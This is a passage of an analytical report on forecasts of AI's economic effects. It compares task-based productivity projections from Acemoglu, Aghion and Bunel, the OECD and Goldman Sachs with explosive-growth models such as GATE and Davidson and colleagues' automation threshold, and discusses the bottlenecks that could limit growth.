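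The researchers also had to drop respondents whose answers were inconsistent. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance to a scenario with 8 percent growth cannot also be 90 percent sure that growth will stay below 6 percent, and answers like these make v_S negative. Karger and colleagues report dropping 11 to 21 percent of economists, depending on the question, although their appendix lists 15.6 percent for GDP growth in the late 2040s and 7.0 percent for 2025–29. They note that the cause may sometimes be a poor fit of the normal distribution rather than muddled beliefs. The exclusions probably favour their conclusion somewhat, because the answers most likely to be excluded are those that combine a high probability of rapid progress with a large effect on growth.

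Disagreement within scenarios may also have nothing to do with AI, because economists differ about immigration, ageing, trade and the underlying trend of productivity. In the slow scenario, where AI changes little, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s runs from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, a range more than half as wide as in the rapid scenario. Some of the 19.4 percent would therefore remain without AI.

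On balance, the survey supports what Karger and colleagues say about economists, more strongly for the 2020s than for the 2040s. Cunningham's diagnosis fits the published projections better, but differences over AI capability still leave much of the gap between those projections unexplained.

### Evidence that could bring forecasters together

If forecasters differ mainly about capability, better measurement of AI should reduce the disagreement before growth changes. In his conference notes, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) asks for more theory and more metrics of capability, and for models that forecast AI progress from its causes. He thinks a sceptical economist who became convinced that AI would soon do most work should make a forecast close to an AI optimist's.

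The survey suggests that such an economist would move much less. With D at 1.4 points, raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 10 to 20 percent should raise a growth forecast by only 0.14 points. The main survey's median economist and LEAP's differ by roughly those 10 percentage points in probability, and both gave an all-things-considered forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–29. For the late 2040s, LEAP's median forecast was 3.0 percent, half a point above the main survey's, but two small samples with different members could easily differ by that much for other reasons.

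If the dispute is about economic effects, the useful evidence concerns what happens once AI can do a job. Karger and colleagues report that economists with similar views of AI progress still differ on how fast firms adopt AI, whether new jobs offset the loss of old ones, how long productivity lags behind adoption, and how governments respond. Coey (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that economists expect bottlenecks in production to limit growth severely and AI researchers mostly do not. Industries where AI already does much of the work could provide evidence on this, because AI's capability there is no longer in question.

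The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, expects to learn over time whose predictions were most accurate. The growth figure for 2025–29 will not be enough to show this, because the economists' disagreement within scenarios is about 0.6 points for that period, while each economist's own uncertainty is typically about 1.3 points. Most outcomes will therefore be compatible with most of their forecasts. A new survey could show sooner whether the economists disagree about AI or about its economic effects if it described AI's abilities in 2045 as well as in 2030, treated software and robots separately, and asked for growth forecasts at a stated level of AI adoption.

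## Projections built up from tasks

Most mainstream projections of AI's effect on productivity start from lists of the tasks people do at work. Economists estimate what share of those tasks AI can take on or speed up and how much money it saves on each, then multiply the two. The method is attractive because they can compare every number with evidence. Even so, economists using the same formula have reached results that differ by a factor of ten.

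### From cheaper tasks to a more productive economy

If billing makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs and software makes billing a quarter cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5 percent less. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

These projections weight each task by its share of GDP, following a version of Hulten's theorem. Forecasters don't need to know how the tasks fit together, because a task's share of costs already reflects how much a small improvement in it is worth. This holds only if prices are close to costs, so the shares are misleading where firms with market power charge far more than their costs.

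The theorem also holds only for small changes. Suppose AI cuts costs by 15.4 percent on tasks that make up 4.6 percent of the economy, as in the calculation described below. The formula gives a gain of 0.71 percent. The constant-elasticity function gives 0.74 percent if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and 0.84 percent if it is 2, so the formula is a close approximation. But if AI cut costs by 90 percent on 40 percent of the economy, the formula would give 36 percent, while the exact gain would be about 90 percent with σ at 0.5 and 360 percent with σ at 2. For changes that large, the formula underestimates the gain, which depends mainly on σ, a quantity the formula omits.

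### Acemoglu's four numbers

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated in 2024 and gives the lowest projection in Cunningham's comparison. The calculation needs four inputs.

The exposed share of GDP, 19.9 percent, comes from *GPTs are GPTs*. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, by how much of each task a language model could do. The ratings are judgements, not results of trials.

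Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23 percent of the work exposed to computer vision would be profitable to automate. Costs are easier to model for computer vision than for language models.

The labour saving of 27 percent is the average of two experimental results, a 14 percent gain among customer service staff and a 40 percent gain in professional writing. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 15.4 percent.

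Multiplying gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7 percent over ten years and 0.07 percentage points a year. The 2024 draft put the ten-year gain at 0.71 percent, and the published version puts it at 0.66. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks with clear measures of success. AI may save less on tasks where the right decision depends on context and the outcome is hard to judge. Allowing for this reduced the draft's estimate to less than 0.55 percent, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the paper.

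His estimate for GDP also counts the effect of extra investment and is higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and shows the effect of replacing each one, first alone and then combined with the replacements in the rows above.

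| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Points a year, this change alone | Points a year, changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Share of exposed work profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The largest change is in exposure, and it is also the hardest to defend. The 60 percent figure comes from a study that compares what AI can do with the abilities each job requires. It is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. But AI may have abilities that a job requires and still be unable to do most of the work, so the higher figure partly reflects a looser definition of exposure.

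Their case on profitability is stronger. The 23 percent figure is for computer vision at the costs of the time, and using it for a ten-year projection assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated how the share would rise as costs fell. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent.

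The higher estimate of labour saving includes a programming experiment with a 56 percent gain, which Acemoglu left out because the assignment was so narrow, and uses the later, larger gain in customer service. Both calculations treat a productivity gain as a cost saving of the same size, but an employee who handles 25 percent more enquiries per hour spends only 20 percent less time on each one.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by setting every input to its lowest and then its highest defensible value. They also make an estimate from earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the information technology boom. A similar rise from AI would be larger than their central estimate from tasks, but it would end once firms had adopted the technology.

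### The OECD, Penn Wharton, Goldman Sachs and the IMF

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, made the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection. He keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent but puts exposure at 40 percent of GDP, although both economists use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Those ratings sort tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could do. Arnon counts a task as exposed if AI could do at least half of it. He says Acemoglu excluded the group from 50 to 90 percent because he misread its score as meaning exactly 50 percent. Including that group, along with a smaller difference in weights, doubles the exposed share and would double Acemoglu's result to 0.14 points a year.

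Arnon also assumes that the labour saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and the affected share of GDP from just under 10 to about 15 percent. He bases the timing of the gains on how quickly personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread. Between 40 and 50 percent of workers were using these technologies ten years after launch. AI's contribution to TFP growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and falls to about half that by the end of the 2030s. From 2035 to 2055 AI adds only about another 1.5 percent to output, or less than 0.1 points a year. On this timetable, automating existing tasks would explain little of the half-point rise in TFP growth that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect by the late 2040s.

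The OECD's estimates for the G7 countries are higher, mainly because they assume wider use of AI. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) expect between 30 and about 60 percent of American firms to use AI in core business functions by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, like computers and the internet, or like mobile phones. They generously assume that those firms use it for every exposed task. They put the gain on each task at 30 percent and treat it as a gain in TFP, reasoning that a faster worker also needs less time at a desk and a computer. They don't scale it down by labour's share of costs, whereas Acemoglu does. If half of all work were exposed and 60 percent of firms used AI, the gain would be 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 9 percent over ten years, against about 5 percent with Acemoglu's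 adjustment.

The projected gain in labour productivity growth, which also includes the effect of extra equipment, is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain. It is only 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan, partly because finance, software and professional services make up a smaller part of their economies. A companion review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), puts the American gain in TFP at 0.3 to 0.7 points, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

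People often confuse Goldman Sachs's estimate of how much AI could eventually raise GDP with its forecast of when the effect would arrive. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, March 2023) estimated that AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent. The bank's summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, adds that productivity growth could rise by 1.5 percentage points over ten years. That October, the bank's economists forecast that AI would add 0.1 points to American GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023).

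The later forecast rests on the finding that AI could ultimately automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. That is not far above Acemoglu's exposed share. But if AI took over all of that work and saved its whole labour cost, Acemoglu's formula would give 0.25 × 0.57 = 14 percent over ten years, about the size of the 1.5-point figure. (This is only a comparison of magnitudes. Goldman's economists do not derive their figure this way.)

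The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that effective adoption of AI could add up to 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, Financial Express reported from a Reuters event in 2026. This is an upper estimate and includes countries where unreliable electricity and poor connections hold adoption back, so it is not directly comparable with the American estimates.

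| Projection | What it measures | AI's contribution | Main reason for the gap with Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP growth over ten years | 0.07 points a year | – |
| Arnon | US TFP and GDP levels | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | Twice the exposed share; savings that grow |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth over ten years | 0.68 points a year | Three times the exposed share; cheaper computing |
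| Filippucci and colleagues | US and UK labour productivity growth over ten years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Wider adoption; no reduction for labour's share; extra equipment counted |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Productivity growth over a ten-year period | 1.5 points a year | Much fuller automation of exposed work |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | US GDP growth in 2034 | 0.4 points | Fuller automation, but late adoption |
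| IMF, 2026 | World GDP growth, medium term | Up to 0.5 points a year | Effective adoption; GDP instead of TFP |

### What the method leaves out

Acemoglu distinguishes four ways AI can raise productivity: it can automate tasks that people do now, help people do their tasks better, improve machines in tasks that are already automatic, and create new tasks. The four inputs cover only the first two of these. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the four ways as its starting point.

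Leaving out the improvement of machines may be the most serious gap. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster across American sectors. If the 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation moved to machines that improved 3 points a year faster than people, annual TFP growth would rise by about 0.14 points. This is twice his figure, and the gain would not stop after ten years. With 40 percent of tasks, the increase would be 1.2 points. These figures depend on the automated tasks keeping their share of total costs. If tasks are complements, that share shrinks as the tasks get cheaper, and the effect on growth fades.

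New tasks and products are harder to estimate. Past technologies created new occupations, and a list of today's tasks cannot include those that AI may create. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter but told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet." He also argues that some of them, such as new forms of manipulation, could raise measured output while making people worse off. Arnon leaves out new tasks too, along with changes in product quality.

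The formula also leaves out research, so Aghion and Bunel regard their estimate as a possible lower bound, though they note that somebody still has to test the millions of candidate materials an AI system might propose. They also warn that the gains could be smaller than they estimate, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power and could keep out the newcomers who would otherwise spread the gains.

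Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. Marginal Revolution objects mainly to the size of this result, and considers an extra 0.71 percentage points of TFP growth every year plausible. Acemoglu defends the ten-year limit in his column *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. He writes that nobody can predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but that most effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. This is a reasonable argument about adoption, because firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. It does not justify holding AI's cost and quality at their early values for the whole decade, since he expects improvements to contribute to those effects. His projection covers only 2024 to 2034, so it cannot show that growth will be slow in 2050, and he does not claim that it can.

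### How far newer models have overtaken the exposure scores

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against the language models of 2023, which mostly answered one request at a time. Their broader measure, which the OECD uses in its medium and fast scenarios, allows for some progress by including what those models could do with additional software built around them. The systems that now carry out long assignments with tools are partly the result of such software, but they also use much stronger models than those of 2023.

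The OECD estimates that between 50 and 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services are already exposed to AI, so exposure scores for office work have limited room to rise. In farming, mining and construction the share is only 10 to 30 percent, and raising it much would depend more on better robots than on better language models.

Newer models have probably made the estimates of savings more outdated than the exposure score. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programming experiments used early versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. If current systems save 54 percent of labour costs instead of 27, and firms find it profitable to use them for all exposed work, Acemoglu's result rises to about 0.6 percentage points a year with the same exposure score.

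Anthropic has applied the same accounting using a more recent source for these inputs, its records of how people use its Claude models. Its estimates range from 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). This supports the view that the early inputs are too low, but people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well, so savings on those tasks probably overstate the average. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

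Updating the inputs would not make this method forecast explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task and eliminated all labour costs, Acemoglu's formula would give a total gain of 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. The approximation is unreliable for so large a change, but growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output by about fourteen over the same ten years. Growth that fast would have to come from processes the formula omits, such as machines building more machines and AI speeding up research.

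## Models in which AI speeds up its own improvement and the economy

An economy can spend part of its output on machines that produce more output, but it cannot buy more people in the same way. In the standard growth model, if capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 32 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32 percent, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. If machines could do everything workers do, doubling them would double output, and the larger output would pay for the next doubling.

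Research depends on people too. If AI systems can do research, higher output can pay for more AI researchers, whose work improves technology and raises output again. This loop can raise the growth rate. Davidson thinks it broke around 1880, and AI systems that do research would restore it.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, trace the economic version of this idea to a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019). Its core is a single equation:

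dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

A is the capability of machines that improve themselves, and φ measures the returns to that process. If φ is negative, each improvement is harder to achieve than the last and the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if φ is positive, capability goes to infinity in finite time. The equation gives the condition for such an explosion, but φ combines several forces that nobody can observe together, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research machines can do. Later models separate these forces.

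### Growth when output can buy labour

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons to expect growth of 30 percent a year or more once AI can replace most human labour.

One way growth could accelerate is that production and research reinforce each other. Let r be the returns to research, and let d be the percentage by which output rises when all purchasable inputs rise by one percent. Growth accelerates if r + d is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for American TFP, so d has to exceed 0.68. A second factory with the same machines, AI staff and site as the first should produce as much as the first, which suggests that d is close to 1 unless some important input cannot be copied. If d is 1, doubling the inputs doubles output directly and eventually also improves technology by about 25 percent.

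Growth could also be very fast without any technical progress, if AI workers are cheap enough to build. In a model with fixed technology, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on a common estimate of the human brain's computing power and the hardware prices of the time. The economy would then need to save and invest 20 percent of its output, a rate that many rich countries have reached.

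This result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would offset that in about eight years if they halve every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Robots are a bigger difficulty. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a current industrial robot at around $100,000 but leave it out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83 percent. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production could make robots much cheaper, but the argument is far stronger for an economy of office work than for one that includes farming and construction.

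Their remaining argument does not depend on a lasting change in the growth rate. They think automation could raise output a hundredfold in total even if people still did a tenth of tasks. Growth would average 30 percent a year or more if that increase took less than about 17 years, and 12 percent a year if it took 40.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Erdil and Besiroglu examine what happens once AI can do the work, while *GATE* (2025) also simulates how AI reaches that point. In *GATE*, investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of algorithms. Developers use some of it to train AI systems, and larger training runs allow AI to automate more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside people. Part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.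 A hypothetical planner sets investment to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

The two GATE figures that Cunningham quotes come from different settings. GATE's standard settings can produce growth of more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) write that they were surprised to see such large effects well before full automation. They then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks. With all three, growth at 40 percent automation falls to 12 percent a year, the lower of Cunningham's figures, but it still becomes explosive near full automation.

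The model's near-term predictions are a reason to distrust its numbers. It predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Allowing for investors' doubts and for research benefits that investors can't capture reduces that to about 15 percent, still far more than the world invested. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, since full automation could replace labour that now earns about $50 trillion a year. But they accept that investors may see obstacles that the model omits, such as regulation or the cost of robots. If so, the model's growth figures are also too high, because this investment pays for the digital workers.

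GATE would show even faster growth if it included technical progress outside AI, but its developers explain that this would often make future consumption infinite, which their method of choosing investment cannot handle. The model also lets software do physical work without robots, which raises its growth estimates. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how AI, investment and growth interact.

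### A condition for explosive growth

The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues combines these loops in one condition, with terms that economists can try to measure. (One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.) The model has four sectors: the production of goods and services, research on AI software, research on computing hardware, and general research, which raises TFP in the rest of the economy. In each sector AI does some of the tasks and people do the others. Growth is explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if:

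f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's labour tasks that AI has automated: f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research. Each β measures how quickly research in that field gets harder. There is no separate term for duplicated effort, so the returns to research, r, equal 1/β. α is capital's share of income, and 1−α is labour's.

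The condition follows from asking what happens when the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. AI labour here means the amount of work that AI systems can do, which depends on how much the economy spends on computing, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of it. The extra 1 percent leads to further AI labour in four ways:

- In production, AI does a share f_Y of the tasks, so output eventually rises by f_Y percent. If spending on computing is a constant share of output, it also rises by f_Y percent.
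- In software research, effective research effort rises by f_S percent. Over time this makes the software f_S/β_S percent better, so the same chips do that much more work.
- In hardware research, effort rises by f_H percent, and a dollar eventually buys f_H/β_H percent more computing power.
- In general research, effort rises by f_A percent and TFP by f_A/β_A percent. Higher TFP raises output, which pays for more buildings and ordinary machines, which raise output again. Once this has run its course, the effect on output is 1/(1−α) times the initial one.

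(Production also gets this extra boost from ordinary capital. AI labour raises output by only (1−α)·f_Y percent at first, and the two factors of 1−α cancel.)

The left side of the condition is the sum of the four effects. If the sum is 0.5, an extra 1 percent of AI labour brings another 0.5 percent, then 0.25, and so on, and the total approaches 2 percent. Growth is then faster than it would be without AI, but steady. If the sum is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before and growth accelerates.

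### What share of tasks AI would have to automate

Davidson and colleagues take values for β from studies of past research: about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. If labour's share of income is 0.6 and AI automates the same fraction f of tasks in every sector, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 7.5f. The sum passes 1 when AI has automated 13 percent of tasks. The table applies the condition to other cases and shows how the thresholds change if hardware research gets harder much faster than it has in the past.

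| Where AI automates tasks | Share needed with β_H = 0.2 | Share needed with β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
| Production and general research | 65% | 65% |
| General research only | Impossible | Impossible |

(Where the share is 100 percent, the sum reaches 1 exactly, so growth accelerates only if there is also some automation in another sector.)

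Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the sum in the all-sector case. β_H is so low because chips have improved enormously compared with the growth in research effort. In their column, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in production. With the rounded values used here, it does five times as much as automating a task in production and about nine times as much as automating one in general research. Either way, the low threshold depends on chips continuing to improve as readily as they have for sixty years. If engineers are approaching the limits of current chip designs, the second column of figures may be the better guide.

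Automation matters more the closer the economy is to the threshold. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, an initial boost to AI labour ends up 1.4 times as large when that share is 4 percent, 2.5 times as large at 8 percent, and about 10 times as large at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate.

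The thirteen percent condition requires fuller automation than cautious economists expect, although the figure looks close to theirs. Arnon expects AI to affect a similar share of American GDP but forecasts only a small gain. In his projection, AI saves less than half of the labour cost of those tasks, and people remain necessary for the rest. Under the condition, an automated task needs no human labour, so AI labour alone can expand it. AI would have to reach this level in chip research and general science as well as in office work.

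The rapid scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues meets that requirement. In that scenario, AI can do most of the work in every sector, and the sum would be far above 1 even if it counted only production and general research. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth for the scenario must either expect firms to leave most of the work to people or reject one of the model's assumptions.

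The assumption most likely to be rejected is that σ equals 1. If it does, an automated task keeps the same share of total costs however cheap and abundant AI labour becomes, so each further percentage increase in AI labour has the same percentage effect. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people increasingly hold back the rest. The history of chip design gives some reason to doubt that σ is 1. Engineers once drew chip layouts by hand, and computers have since taken over far more than 20 percent of their work without setting off explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over further tasks fast enough to offset the drag. The 13 percent figure leaves out this requirement about the speed of automation.

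### From a threshold to a date

The condition gives no timing, because it compares the size of each round of growth with the last but leaves out how long a round takes. General research may need decades to produce its full effect. As a simple example, suppose AI labour L starts at 1 and grows at a rate g·L^ε, where ε measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. L then becomes infinite after 1/(ε·g) years. With ε at 0.3, that takes 3.3 years if growth starts at 100 percent a year and 33 years if it starts at 10 percent. With ε at 0.03, it takes ten times as long in each case. An economy just past the threshold could therefore take many decades to reach a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

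Their simulation reaches a singularity much sooner, within six years. They assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, and they base the starting speeds on recent trends in AI. In the condition, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add 0.33, so the sum is well above the threshold. AI also starts out growing very fast. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together these amount to a roughly tenfold increase each year.

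Both parts of the result are uncertain. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would fall to 0.99 and there would be no singularity. The stock of computing power has also grown so fast partly because companies have increased spending on it much faster than the economy has grown, which cannot continue for long. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The six-year figure also depends on automation of software research that has not yet happened.

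### Regulation and physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They take regulation seriously because training and running advanced AI needs large data centres, which governments can find and control. Governments could also require human supervision in hospitals or courts, or stop developers from using copyrighted data. But they argue that restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, even as the potential gains grew and the cost of training AI fell. They compare such restrictions to Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and blueprints until Parliament gave up the bans.

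That reply applies better to world growth than to American growth. Smuggling spread British technology abroad, but it would not help an American hospital use AI that American law forbids. A large country could slow its own growth through such laws without any international agreement, although competition with faster-growing countries would make them harder to keep.

Physical limits eventually constrain growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people now use, and buildings and roads cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even if each unit required as much land and energy as it does today. At 30 percent a year, that growth would take about 17 years, long enough to count as explosive.

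The speed of construction is a more immediate limit than the amount of land or sunlight. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached around 15 percent at its peak, and Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help an economy build twice as fast. But China was largely adopting equipment and methods that other countries had already developed, so its growth is weak evidence about a country that has to invent its own. Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to make a rough estimate of a 40 percent chance that growth meets another lasting obstacle before it speeds up tenfold. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one such obstacle, the slowdown in population growth. Their final figure is substantially lower, because returns to labour and capital today seem comfortably above the level that acceleration requires.

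If five independent objections to explosive growth each had only a 15 percent chance of being right, there would still be a 56 percent chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the objections they consider are not independent, since many depend on σ and on how well very capable AI could get around obstacles. They still give roughly even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their estimate is a judgement informed by models that nobody has been able to test on an economy where labour can be bought like equipment.

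### Whether millions of AI researchers can work at once

The models also assume that research speeds up without limit as researchers are added, because the usual idea production function has no ceiling. This assumption matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, starts from the expectation that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. With that function, even if λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.75, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 32,000 times faster, so a year's work takes about 17 minutes.

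Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing add little more than one would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. Some computations in each training run depend on earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

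Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as good simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of the supply of researchers and the number this technology can accommodate. If parallelization technology keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard models are right. If it lags behind that supply but improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

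In Davidson and colleagues' condition, a binding limit of this kind would reduce the three research terms, which make up most of the sum. It would leave f_Y unchanged, because each additional identical factory would still add as much output as the last. Output could then keep growing quickly as more machines were built, but the six-year simulation would no longer hold, because it depends mainly on software research.

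Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly. AI systems doing research can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with machines could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Individual systems may also get better at choosing which experiments to run, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. At present, however, copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, so a large team of them is less useful than its size suggests.

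Nobody has measured how fast this limit on the useful size of a research group rises, and past growth in AI performance does not show it, because human research teams were seldom large enough to reach it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the effect of adding researchers from the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the useful size of a group rises, and how much investment that takes.

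## Bottlenecks that could hold growth back

The 13 percent threshold that Davidson and colleagues calculate assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1. Many economists think σ is well below 1, in which case the tasks people still do would limit the gains from automating the rest.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose AI makes some tasks unlimited and leaves the others exactly as they were. Let s be the share of total costs that went to those other tasks before the change. In the constant-elasticity production function, output Y satisfies:

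Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (term for the automated tasks) + (term for the remaining tasks)

In competitive markets, each group's share of costs equals its term divided by the left side, so the second term is s times the original left side. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the first term falls to zero as the automated tasks become unlimited. Only the second term is left:

Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = s · Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

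Y_new / Y_old = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows this ceiling, the largest factor by which output can rise.

| Share of costs in the remaining tasks (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 67% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 million |

As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit. The first two rows are examples from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third of GDP, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

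Two forecasters could agree that AI will do half of all work by 2050, at no cost, and still predict very different growth. Spread over 24 years, the ceiling for s = 0.5 adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if σ is 0.2, 2.9 points if it is 0.5, and 12 points if it is 0.8. The first figure is consistent with the economists' forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues, and the last would put growth well into double digits.

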